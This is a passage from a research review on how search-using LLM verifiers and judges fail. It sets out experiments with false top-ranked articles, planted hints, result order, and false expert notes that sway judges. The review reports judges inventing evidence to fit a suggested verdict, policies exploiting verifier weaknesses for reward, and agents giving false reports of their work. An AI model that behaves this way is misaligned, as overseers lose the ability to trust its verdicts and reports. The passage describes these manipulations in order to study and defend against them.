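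Prompt length is unlikely to be the main reason the open models score lower with the answer in view. Replacing the short passage with up to 6,000 characters of the web page left their scores between 0.58 and 0.68, well above their scores with the answer in view. The position or format of the added text could still have confused them. Swapping in an answer that denies the claim would help test this, because a model that trusts the surrounding text should then reject the claim more often, while a confused one might not.

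When a verifier is used in training, this failure defeats much of the purpose of searching. The verifier treats the policy's own statement as evidence that the statement is true, even when the decisive passage is in the prompt. This also happens with errors that the verifier doesn't share, so choosing a verifier with different beliefs wouldn't prevent it. Verifiers can also defer to an explicitly suggested verdict, but here the answer only appeared beside the claim. The much smaller losses for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that stronger models are less vulnerable. The claims in this test had already been rewritten to stand alone, so the models had little need for the extra text.

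### Believing one false page

A verifier can also trust a document too much. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial internets of thousands of linked articles about invented events. About 43% of the sites had low credibility. Models could search and read without limit before answering questions such as which event happened first. In the adversarial condition, the first search also returned one false article as its top result. This article was written for the question's topic and was full of plausible but invented details.

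GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% without the false article to 18.2% with it. Accuracy also fell from 48.4% to 16.7% for o3, from 39.0% to 8.4% for o1, and from 27.2% to 3.8% for GPT-4o. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost no questions correctly in either condition. People who tried a sample of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

The models did little extra checking when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question, compared with 6.45 in the normal condition. The models also remained highly confident in their wrong answers. In a case like this, agreement with the first page is a poor reason to stop searching, because the true articles are still available.

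Shah and Ozgur removed questions that a strong model could answer without tools, so the models rarely had prior knowledge that would expose the false article. They attribute the collapse to excessive trust in the top result, but they report results only for a false article that was both ranked first and tailored to the question. Testing the same article lower in the list would show how much of the effect came from its position.

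The models also had no instructions about judging sources or looking for corroboration, and none of them is current. The results are therefore better evidence of the errors a basic search agent can make than of how often today's verifiers make them. A verifier with the same weakness could pass a false claim or reject a true one on the basis of a single page.

### Stubborn and credulous in turn

The same model can both resist genuine evidence and accept false evidence. In PAVE's main test, Llama3-8B corrected only 30.80% of its confident errors when shown genuine evidence, and kept only 29.95% of its confident correct verdicts when shown false evidence. Simply trusting its memory or simply trusting documents would not explain both results.

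*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024), by Jian Xie, Kai Zhang and colleagues, found that language models readily accepted a coherent, convincing document that contradicted their memory when they saw no opposing evidence. When they also saw evidence that agreed with their memory, they tended to favor that evidence. The same model could therefore look credulous or stubborn depending on which documents it received.

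Suppose a verifier believes that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. If its search returns only the Nobel citation, it may give up the belief. If a query that repeats the claim also returns a page crediting relativity, the verifier may explain the citation away, because the page gives it an apparent reason to keep the belief it already favoured. Biased searching and biased reading can therefore reinforce each other, and the chance that a verifier heeds counter-evidence depends on what else the search returned. Better queries might improve its reading as well as its search results by leaving out the page that agrees with the error.

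In the Synthetic Web experiment, models had access to true articles as well as the false one. Their memory gave them no reason to favour either side, so a prominent, detailed article could determine their answer. PAVE's false passages had a different advantage because they usually appeared without competing evidence.

Telling a verifier to trust documents more may correct more of its false beliefs, but it can also make the verifier easier to mislead. A developer who measured only the correction rate would miss the second effect. Trusting documents more would still tend to make the verifier's errors more independent of the policy's, because the verifier's errors would depend more on what the web contains than on what the verifier believes. This gain in independence would be smallest for misconceptions that the web also repeats.

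## Experiments that separate failures of search from failures of reading

When a verifier runs its own search and reaches a wrong verdict, researchers can't tell from the verdict alone whether the search missed the counter-evidence, the model didn't open it, or the model opened it but disregarded it. To find out, they need to know in advance which documents settle the question, and then log every list of results and every page the model opens.

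One way to separate the two failures is to label a fixed library by hand. BrowseComp-Plus pairs 830 difficult questions with about 100,000 documents, and annotators marked an average of 2.9 documents per question as sufficient to derive the answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a failure to use evidence only if the search had returned such a document. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a failure in choosing which page to open. The answer to one question was the Taj-ul-Masajid mosque, and the search results included three of the four pages that held the evidence. The agent instead opened a page listing the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque".

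Labels like these show where a failure occurred but not whether a false belief caused it. To test that, an experimenter has to change what the model believes or has been told and keep everything else the same.

### A planted hypothesis

To separate failures of search from failures of reading, Xiao and Yu tested ten models in small fictional worlds. A program generated 19 to 29 documents for each world and labelled each by the answer it supported. The documents were typically 17 or 18 words long. One world asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. The right answer is Dagny Vantiel, but some documents name Maren Corvane. In each world of this kind, three firsthand records from the time support the right author, three later records support the wrong one, and the rest are about other things. A model that reads both sides has to work out that the firsthand records are better evidence.

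The models could run a keyword search, which returned the titles and short snippets of up to three documents, or open a document in full. They had to answer after eight tool calls in total. In the control condition, they received only the question. In the test condition, the user added a hint, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and asked the model to check.

Repeating the hint in the search query is unusually risky in this set-up because the three records that support the wrong author can fill a whole page of results.

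### Where each model went wrong

Each model tried 200 worlds with and without the hint. In this table, the arrows run from the rate without the hint to the rate with it:

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Counter-evidence surfaced (%) | Counter-evidence opened (%) | Wrong author chosen after opening it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 |
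| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 79.5 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77.0 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 0 → 0 |

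The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, is missing because many of its responses were empty, more often in one condition than in the other.

The two GPT-5.6 models lost the most accuracy, mainly because their searches stopped returning counter-evidence. With the hint, 68% of Sol's queries contained the suggested name, up from 15%. The share of Luna's searches that returned more documents for the wrong author than for the right one rose from 40% to 84%. Both models still mostly read well. They opened counter-evidence nearly every time it appeared in their results, and Sol never chose the wrong author after doing so.

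With the hint, by contrast, Qwen3-Next's searches usually still returned counter-evidence, but the model opened any of it in only 39% of the trials where they did, down from 77% without the hint. Titles and snippets can reveal which author a document supports, so the model may have skipped documents because they disagreed with the hint.

With a hint, Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 found and opened counter-evidence about as often as without one, or only slightly less often, but they chose the wrong author more often after reading that evidence. MiniMax already made this mistake in 23% of cases without a hint, so the hint worsened an existing weakness in weighing sources. GLM-5 almost never made this mistake without a hint.

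The hint also changes which trials the last column covers. Luna opened counter-evidence in only 41 trials with the hint, and those may have been the easier ones, so its drop from 19% to 12% doesn't show that the hint improved its reading.

The results rule out a change in accuracy of more than five points for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, and narrowly fail to do so for Sonnet 5. With the hint, Opus 5 put the suggested name in 29% of its queries, up from 16% without it, with no detectable loss of accuracy. Repeating the suggested name in some queries is evidently harmless if the model also runs other queries and reads the results well.

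Even without a hint, counter-evidence did not turn up in about a quarter of the worlds, so an unbiased verifier could still miss it.

### Telling the model to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu then added one of two instructions to the prompts of six models, leaving the wrong hint in place. One told the model to search for evidence against its current leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to read at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, compared with no added instruction:

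| Model | Seek disconfirmation: opened counter-evidence | Seek disconfirmation: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
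| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Seeking disconfirmation recovered nearly all the accuracy that Sol had lost because of the hint and about two-thirds of what Luna had lost. Reading both sides helped these models roughly half as much. A likely reason is that the instruction to read both sides covers only candidates the model has already seen. If every result names Maren Corvane, the model can comply without looking for another author.

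With the instruction, GLM-5 improved by 30.1 points, although it opened counter-evidence hardly more often than before. It had lost only 21.2 points to the hint, so the instruction must have done more than cancel the hint's effect. GLM-5 had not chosen an author in about a fifth of trials, with or without the hint. The instruction may have made it more likely to choose one, or better at weighing the two sides.

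MiniMax opened counter-evidence more often and became less accurate. This may be because the instruction targets whatever the model currently believes. If MiniMax was leaning towards the right author, it would have searched for evidence against that author, which three documents in each world provide. A verifier told to search for evidence against the claim under test would have a fixed target, but it might reject more true claims.

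These tests were exploratory and used one wording per instruction, but they show that the rate at which a model opens counter-evidence is a poor measure of whether an instruction works.

### The order of the results

In the test by Shah and Ozgur, the misleading article was always the top result. Xiao and Yu isolated the effect of position by swapping two documents on the first page of results.

In one of these worlds, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page contained one document naming Ines Ashdown, the right answer, another naming Maren Morrow, and a neutral one. The models received no hint and could make only three calls. Across the worlds, putting the wrong candidate's document first made models choose that candidate more often, by between 7.6 points (GLM-5) and 66.0 points (MiniMax). The effect was clear for nine of the ten models but uncertain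 for Fable 5 because some responses were missing.

The models that had resisted the hint were also affected, with an increase of 15.0 points for Sonnet 5, 16.5 for Sonnet 4.6 and 26.0 for Opus 5. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right candidate in 58 of 200 trials. It never chose the wrong candidate in those 58 trials, but it chose the wrong candidate in roughly 40% of the others. A model that reads carefully can therefore still be misled if it stops after the first page it opens.

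The order effect almost disappeared when the models received all the evidence in full at the start, without having to search. Only Qwen3-Next still showed a detectable effect, of 7.5 points. But removing the search also changed how much evidence the models saw. Each world had three documents for the right candidate and two for the wrong one, so a model that received all five could choose the candidate with more support. A model with three calls could search once and open two documents, which might leave it with one for each side. It may then have chosen the candidate listed first to break the tie. This could explain why Sol chose the wrong candidate in 69% of the 193 trials in which it had opened a document for the right one.

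The study's third experiment suggests that past searches can also keep a model searching unproductively. Xiao and Yu started some models with a record of ten unproductive steps and measured how often they switched to a more productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched every time when it had no record, 87% of the time after an equally long record of neutral searches, and only 23.5% of the time after the unproductive record. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the unproductive record than after the neutral one, and MiniMax showed no difference. Describing the earlier work as another assistant's made no detectable difference. A verifier whose first few queries all echo the claim might likewise be less likely to try a different kind of query.

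### What a planted hint leaves out

The search results don't show why Luna's and Sol's searches favoured the wrong author. The models might have preferred evidence for the suggested author, or they might only have copied the name into their queries. A keyword engine returns the same documents either way. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by rerunning the logged queries with the suggested name deleted. If the results still favoured the wrong author, copying the name could not fully explain the bias.

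The hint also came from a user, and models may have followed it because they treated the user as reliable or tended to agree with users. When the user suggested the right author instead, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points, and Luna, which had lost the most from wrong hints, gained the most. The result is still relevant to verifiers because a claim can also give a verifier a candidate answer. But following suggestions, like echoing, could raise acceptance of all false claims, not just shared errors.

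Xiao and Yu also asked models to state their own hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's improvement was detectable. Self-generated hypotheses matter in practice, since *LiveBrowseComp* found that many of an agent's queries come from its own reasoning. But the models in Xiao and Yu's experiment were guessing about people and books that didn't exist. Their guesses may not have named anyone in the documents, in which case the search would have found nothing to support them.

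Fictional facts are useful because the models can't have memorised the answers, but using them excludes the beliefs that matter most for shared errors. No model has a closed-book belief about the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, so the experiment can't measure how often a verifier accepts false claims it already believes.

An entrenched belief could do more harm than a hint. The user in this experiment admitted to being unsure, while a verifier may be completely confident in its own belief and act on it without prompting. The web may also repeat the same error, whereas the fictional documents were evenly balanced. But a hint stays in the prompt throughout the search, and a belief might influence the wording of queries less if nothing brings it up. No published experiment appears to combine a real, entrenched misconception with free search and a record of each stage, but some come close.

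### A model's own wrong answers

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) asked open-weight models BrowseComp-Plus questions closed-book, then put each model's own wrong answer back into the conversation as something it had already said.

In the first experiment, the models couldn't search and received selected passages instead. When the passages contained the right answer, a confident earlier mistake lowered accuracy by at most two points for Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, but by 16.1 points for Nemotron 3 Nano, a small Nvidia model. When the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer, the models repeated the earlier mistake in 81.8% of the cases where they gave a definite answer.

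Qwen3.5 and Nemotron then ran their own searches on 100 questions, starting from an earlier guess that they had described as uncertain. Starting from the guess raised the share of answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that repeated the guess had retrieved a page containing the right answer. Eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that repeated it had retrieved such a page, but only three of those eight opened it.

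Accuracy changed much less, from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 19% for Nemotron, so the guess must mostly have replaced other wrong answers. In ordinary question answering, one wrong answer is usually as bad as another, but a verifier accepts a false claim only if it reaches the same wrong answer as the policy.

Pagadala and colleagues also tested which stage limited the models. Returning 20 results per search instead of five increased the share of answer-bearing pages retrieved by 8.6 points but hardly changed accuracy. In a smaller test with about 25 questions per model, they put a page with the answer at the top of the first results, but the models still opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy over an unaided search by 57.1 points for Qwen3.5 and 26.0 for Nemotron.

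Nemotron gained less partly because it often failed to finish. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer. If a verifier did this, its default rule would determine the verdict.

The effect of the earlier guess varied between set-ups. Nemotron repeated it in 21 of 100 runs in the main search experiment but in none of 25 unaided runs in the smaller one. Scoring can also create an effect where none exists. In a side test with a small model, 154 of 400 answers counted as correct without a wrong hint and none of 400 with one. Every answer marked wrong was right but ended with a source marker that the scoring program hadn't removed.

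Most of these mistakes were probably guesses rather than firm beliefs, since the researchers didn't require the model to stand by its answer. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) added that requirement. GPT-5 answered 1,223 of 1,266 questions from the original BrowseComp, but when asked again it stood by only 58 of those answers.

Agents then searched for answers to questions where the model had stood by a wrong answer. On MoNaCo, a set of questions that require many documents, GPT-5 scored 30.1% on these questions and 50.2% on control questions. On BrowseComp, it scored about the same on both (29.4% and 28.3%). GPT-5 already knew the answer to 308 of the 433 available MoNaCo controls but only 7 of the 1,215 available BrowseComp controls, so the MoNaCo gap may reflect the advantage of knowing the answer more than the harm of a false belief.

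Instructing GPT-5 to consider other readings of the evidence and report unresolved conflicts made it acknowledge uncertainty more often but did not make it more accurate. On the MoNaCo questions where it held a false belief, the share of its wrong answers that acknowledged uncertainty rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its score fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

### Beliefs that have gone out of date

Outdated beliefs are real beliefs that researchers can test on the live web. For *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) collected cases in which a public figure had died or left office after the models' training data ended. One was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026. They asked eight models directly whether each person was still alive or in office. They also made requests that depended on the answer without mentioning the person, such as asking which veteran British computer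 scientists could write a foreword. They kept a request only if the model recommended the person in all three trials with search turned off.

With a common search tool and high reasoning effort, every model answered at least 97% of the direct questions correctly. For the indirect requests about people who had died, accuracy was typically about 22 points lower. The researchers sorted these failures by whether the agent had seen the evidence, searched for it explicitly, searched for something that might have revealed it, or done none of these. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least three-quarters of the failures involving deaths fell into the last group, in which the models either didn't search or searched only for other parts of the request.

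Higher reasoning effort helped mainly by making the models check. It reduced failures of this kind by an average of 28.9 points and raised accuracy on the indirect requests about deaths by 28.1 points. Even at high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 23% of these requests, but it correctly answered 78% of those for which it searched at least twice.

A policy and a verifier with similar training cut-offs can share an outdated belief. If the policy states that Hoare is alive, the results for direct questions suggest that a verifier with search would nearly always catch the error. But if the policy only recommends him for the foreword, the verifier may never check whether he is alive. Splitting the answer into atomic claims wouldn't necessarily help, because the false assumption doesn't appear in the text.

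Verifiers may do worse on other shared errors than these results suggest. The prompt gave the date and the model's training cut-off, and told it to search before answering questions whose answers might have changed. A verifier that has wrongly learned that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity gets no such warning that its knowledge might be wrong. News reports of a death are also usually clear and easy to find.

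## Judges that find the right evidence and still adopt a suggested verdict

A verifier shows deference when it opens the right page, reads it correctly and still gives the wrong verdict because someone else suggested it. Suppose a verifier reads the Nobel citation and concludes that Einstein won the 1921 prize for the photoelectric effect. It then passes the claim that he won for relativity because its prompt includes a note that a historian has approved the claim. This mistake doesn't depend on a shared error, since the verifier may never have believed the claim, or on a charitable reading that stretches the citation to cover relativity.

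Deference matters in training because the policy has already asserted every claim the verifier checks, often confidently, and this assertion acts as a suggested verdict. If the verifier gives weight to it, the verifier's errors depend on the policy's errors, even if the two models share no beliefs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that a policy can also improve faster than its verifier during training and may then start to exploit the verifier's weaknesses for reward.

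A judge may disregard evidence it has listed even when nobody has suggested a verdict. Xu had judges list the evidence on both sides before giving a verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 33 one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence, and in 23 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. To attribute a wrong verdict to a suggestion, researchers need to compare that verdict with the one the same judge gives without the suggestion.

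### A false note from an expert

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, made this comparison with judges that could investigate for themselves. Each judge received the full record of an AI agent's work, along with tools for inspecting the result, such as running code, querying a database or searching the web. It had to investigate before deciding whether the agent had completed its task. The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b. (The paper calls the Opus model 4.6 in two places, but its methods and results tables give 4.7.)

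Each judge assessed an item three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted. It then assessed the item three more times with a one-sentence note in its prompt that contradicted this verdict. The note stated, without evidence, that a domain expert had reviewed the work and "determined with confidence" that the agent had met all the requirements, or had left some unmet. Automatic checks supplied the correct answers.

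The table shows how many of the judges' originally correct verdicts became wrong with the note. The last two columns combine the four judges.

| Type of task | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | Note falsely claimed failure | Note falsely claimed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-web claim checking | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% | 53% | 14% |
| Organising files | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% | 50% | 18% |
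| Databases | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% | 61% | 34% |
| Terminal commands | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% | 28% | 5% |
| Software fixes | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% | 21% | 36% |

The paper's headline figure is that the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, which matches Opus's average across the five datasets. Individual results ranged from 3% to 77%, although the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts, of which 36 were overturned.

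A judge's accuracy without notes was a poor guide to how well it resisted false ones. Opus was the most accurate without notes, at 76.3%, but its accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four judges, if it received a false note whenever it was right. Sonnet's would fall only from 74.7% to 66.8%.

In open-web claim checking, the closest of these tasks to factual verification, notes falsely claiming failure overturned 53% of correct approvals, while notes falsely claiming success overturned 14% of correct rejections. These rates imply that about four in five of the correct verdicts were rejections, so the overall figures are low partly because most of the notes falsely claimed success, which was less effective. The 14% matters more for a training reward, because it counts failures that the judges caught without the note but approved with it.

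False claims of success did more damage than false claims of failure only on software fixes. Brown and colleagues suggest that the agents' records often contained passing tests, which may have made a claim of failure harder to believe.

Some verdicts would have changed on a second attempt even without a note, and taking the majority of three runs reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it. When the note gave a hesitant opinion from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work, judges reversed an average of 11% of their correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Unless the weaker note made the judges more stable, chance can account for at most about a third of the main effect.

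### Authority, confidence and position

To find out which features of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 records of failed work and a list of seven or nine possible errors. They measured how many previously unmarked errors it now marked as present. They had no answer key for these errors, so the figures measure a note's influence rather than how often it misled the judge.

| Feature varied | Share of remaining errors marked |
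|---|---|
| Source | Domain expert 80%, reviewer 69%, no source 62%, automated checker 54%, another AI judge 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" 62%, "likely" 41%, "appearing to" 35%, "possibly" 22% |
| Purpose | Asserting that the errors were present 46–65%, asking the judge to check for them 22–24% |
| Position | System prompt 77%, user message at the end 66%, one of the agent's own turns 43% |

The last position is the most relevant to a policy because the policy's statements appear within the record of its work. A suggestion there had a little over half the effect of one in the system prompt, and repeating it across 25 turns made no difference.

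The ranking of sources agrees with earlier work on models without tools. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models gave more weight to opinions labelled as human experts' than to the same opinions labelled as other models'. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found a similar ranking among judges comparing answers, and found that the judges' explanations did not reveal the influence of the labels. A developer who reads only a judge's explanation may therefore miss that the judge deferred to a labelled source.

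### Three ways to reach the suggested verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful changes into three types by comparing each run with the same judge's run without the note.

In over-trust, the judge investigates and reaches the right conclusion, then reverses it to match a suggested verdict. One judge confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 customer records into a database and wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates" success. It then marked the work as failed, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

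A judge hallucinates when it invents evidence or a requirement to justify the suggested verdict. For example, one judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then decided that a hidden checker was probably looking in a different folder.

Under-investigation occurs when the judge stops at the first sign that the suggestion is right. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but created its own 12-row table instead. Given a note claiming success, the judge never looked at the real data and rated the work 95% complete. Without the note, it counted the rows in the real database and rated the same work 25% complete.

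A panel of three language models attributed 75% of Opus's harmful changes and 67% of Sonnet's to over-trust, and only 11% across the two to under-investigation. The open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly across causes. These shares cover both pass-or-fail verdicts and ratings of qualities such as completeness. For pass-or-fail verdicts alone, the panel attributed 46% of the harmful changes across all four judges to over-trust and 33% to hallucination.

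Three people checked 97 of the pass-or-fail cases without seeing the panel's labels. Their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination, so the panel seems to have overcounted invented evidence. The panel matched the human label in 74.2% of cases. (The paper also reports that it recovered 53 of 59 over-trust cases, but 73% of 97 is about 71.)

Over-trust also includes cases other than simple deference. In one open-web case, an agent described an instrument in the Metropolitan Museum as a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, which belongs to the huqin family. Without a note suggesting a verdict, the judge considered this close enough, though the point was debatable and it rejected the work in one of three runs. With a note claiming failure, it found the same facts but called the description "factually incorrect". The note made the judge read the evidence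 more strictly, which resembles charitable reading in reverse. The over-trust figures are therefore best treated as an upper limit on how often the judges knowingly gave up a correct conclusion.

### Does more investigation help?

Longer investigations ended in fewer harmful changes for the open-weight judges but more for the Claude judges. The correlation between the number of turns a judge took and whether its verdict became wrong was −0.27 for gpt-oss-120b, −0.12 for Qwen3-235B, +0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet. The Claude results are the opposite of what would be expected if the judges were simply investigating too little.

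This doesn't show that investigating made the Claude judges defer. The researchers recorded the number of turns but didn't control it, and a difficult task could both take longer to check and leave more room for doubt. A conflict between the note and the evidence could also cause both the extra turns and the reversal, since a judge that notices it might spend more turns trying to reconcile them. The judge in the customer-records case did this, rechecking its count before deferring.

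The correlations are also weak. Turn count accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the Claude judges' outcomes. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling these judges to look harder won't fix the problem. Testing that would require randomly assigning judges to do more or less checking.

### When it makes sense to trust an expert

A judge may be right to change its verdict after hearing from an expert. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time, the judge is right 76% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right in 74% of cases, so the judge should usually adopt the expert's verdict. But if the judge has just counted all 200 records, and such counts are right 99% of the time, the expert is right in only 8% of disagreements. *BASIL* (2025) offers a way to test whether a model changes its mind by the right amount. It asks the model for its probabilities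 before and after new information and compares the change with the one Bayes' rule prescribes.

Brown and colleagues didn't measure probabilities, but their counts suggest that the judges' evidence had some influence. All four judges gave up wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones:

| Judge | Wrong verdicts changed | Correct verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 65% | 38% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 11% |
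| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42% | 28% |

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found the same pattern in models responding to biased prompts, although appeals to authority swayed them more, whether or not the models had been right beforehand.

In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the note always contradicted the judge, so it was right only when the judge was wrong, which was 24% to 30% of the time. At the rates in the table, Opus would have become more accurate overall if the note had been right more than 37% of the time. For the other judges, the threshold was between 25% and 41%. A real expert would probably be right more often than that, so the same deference could be useful in a system whose notes are usually reliable.

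This defence doesn't cover the customer-records case, where the judge had direct evidence and the note gave no reasons. It also doesn't justify deferring to the policy. An expert's verdict is informative because the expert approves some work and rejects the rest. A policy's answer presents every claim as true, so the presence of a claim doesn't help a verifier judge whether it is true. Differences in confidence between claims could help if they reflected the policy's actual uncertainty, but training may remove them if confident answers earn more reward.

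### What warnings cost

Brown and colleagues tried four ways to keep the note from swaying Sonnet 4.6. The simplest was a one-line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. The second required the judge to cite a specific observation for each requirement. The third was a page of guidance based on the judge's past failures, and the fourth was a second review that overturned any "fail" verdict that cited no specific fault.

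The last column of this table is calculated from the reported rates, assuming that the judge starts with 75 correct verdicts out of 100 and that the note contradicts all 100.

| Method | Correct verdicts made wrong | Wrong verdicts corrected | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69 |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | 74 |
| Cite evidence | 16% | 19% | 68 |
| Distilled guidance | 8% | 13% | 72 |
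| Second review | 16% | 29% | 70 |

Brown and colleagues emphasise that the warning reduced helpful changes by more percentage points than harmful ones. But because the judge started with three times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones, the warning still improved its accuracy. It would reduce accuracy only if the notes were right in more than about 42% of disagreements. Sonnet's harmful rate is lower in the full counts, at 11%, so the table is more reliable for comparing the methods than for estimating how much they help. Brown and colleagues also wrote the warning and the guidance knowing what kind of note the judge would face, and they expect more general defences to do worse.

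Some of the lost corrections had been right only by luck. Across the four judges, 29% of the helpful changes came from adopting the note's verdict without new evidence, 38% from reinterpreting evidence the judge already had, and 33% from a new and decisive check. In one open-web case, an agent falsely claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, and the website blocked the judge from opening the list. The judge assumed the claim was plausible when it had no note, but when given a note that the agent had failed, it found an archived copy and saw that the film wasn't on the list. Ideally, a warning would preserve corrections that come from new checks like this one.

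*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar trade-off when judges received a record of whether documents were current. After a warning that the record might be wrong, three of the four judges went back to the documents and caught errors they had missed. Their false alarms also returned to about the level seen with the documents alone. They appear to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing the two in each case.

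The order in which a model receives information may matter too. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply. A judge could do the same before it sees an earlier review. Brown and colleagues' judges saw the note first, so their experiment doesn't show whether judges that recorded their own assessment first would have kept it.

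Measuring only the harm can make a warning look better than it is. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends that tests of user pressure report how often models correct themselves and how often they give in, and check the point at which the two balance. It also found that models with no room to finish their reasoning tended to do both or neither, but with enough room they corrected themselves more often than they gave in.

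### When the suggestion comes from the policy

Brown and colleagues' note came from a supposed expert, who has more authority than a policy defending its own work. But in Niwa and colleagues' experiment, small open models also treated the policy's answer as evidence when it only appeared beside the claim. A policy can also argue for its claim. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that showing models a wrong but plausible justification written by another model lowered their accuracy in every configuration tested. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), judges with screenshots but no tools accepted more failed work when researchers rewrote only the agent's stated reasoning. Warnings reduced this effect but did not remove it.

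Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested verifiers on an agent's false reports about personal-assistant tasks. They planted faults in records of the agent's work and paired each faulty record with a clean version. A verifier's score was the share of faults it detected minus the share of clean versions it wrongly flagged. When the agent's claims contradicted the state of the files and accounts, two existing verifiers scored −0.27 and −0.94, even though they had the full record of the agent's actions.

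The negative scores mean these verifiers flagged the clean versions more often than the faulty ones. A verifier that merely overlooked the contradictions would score about zero, so the way the researchers built the pairs may have contributed. Sanayei and colleagues' own verifier scored 0.90. It compares the agent's reported actions with the final state and checks each piece of evidence against its source before relying on it. In a separate test, removing its access to the agent's actions lowered its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, from 0.96 to 0.81. Removing the evidence check lowered the score by only 0.03.

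None of these experiments varied the policy's argument for a factual claim while a judge searched the web to check the claim. Such a test would show whether good evidence protects a judge from a persuasive policy better than it protected the judges in Brown and colleagues' study from a supposed expert.

### Judges that assess their own model's work

A judge may also favour work by its own model, even when nothing suggests a verdict. Sonnet 4.6 produced the work that Brown and colleagues' judges assessed on the terminal and software tasks. On these tasks, Sonnet changed far fewer of its own correct verdicts than Opus did, and the researchers caution that self-preference could be the reason. However, Sonnet also resisted the note better than Opus on the other three datasets, where the work came from a variety of models, so it may simply be harder to sway.

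One other result could point to self-preference. On the terminal tasks, Sonnet kept all 37 of its wrong verdicts when the note correctly contradicted them, while Opus changed 18 of 41. This would fit self-preference if most of Sonnet's errors were approvals of its own failed work. A clearer test would have both judges assess work by both models.

*K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientists' requests to AI agents, separates self-preference from a judge's general strictness with the formula

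$$SP = (\text{own score} - \text{others' score})_{\text{judge}} - (\text{own score} - \text{others' score})_{\text{peers}}$$

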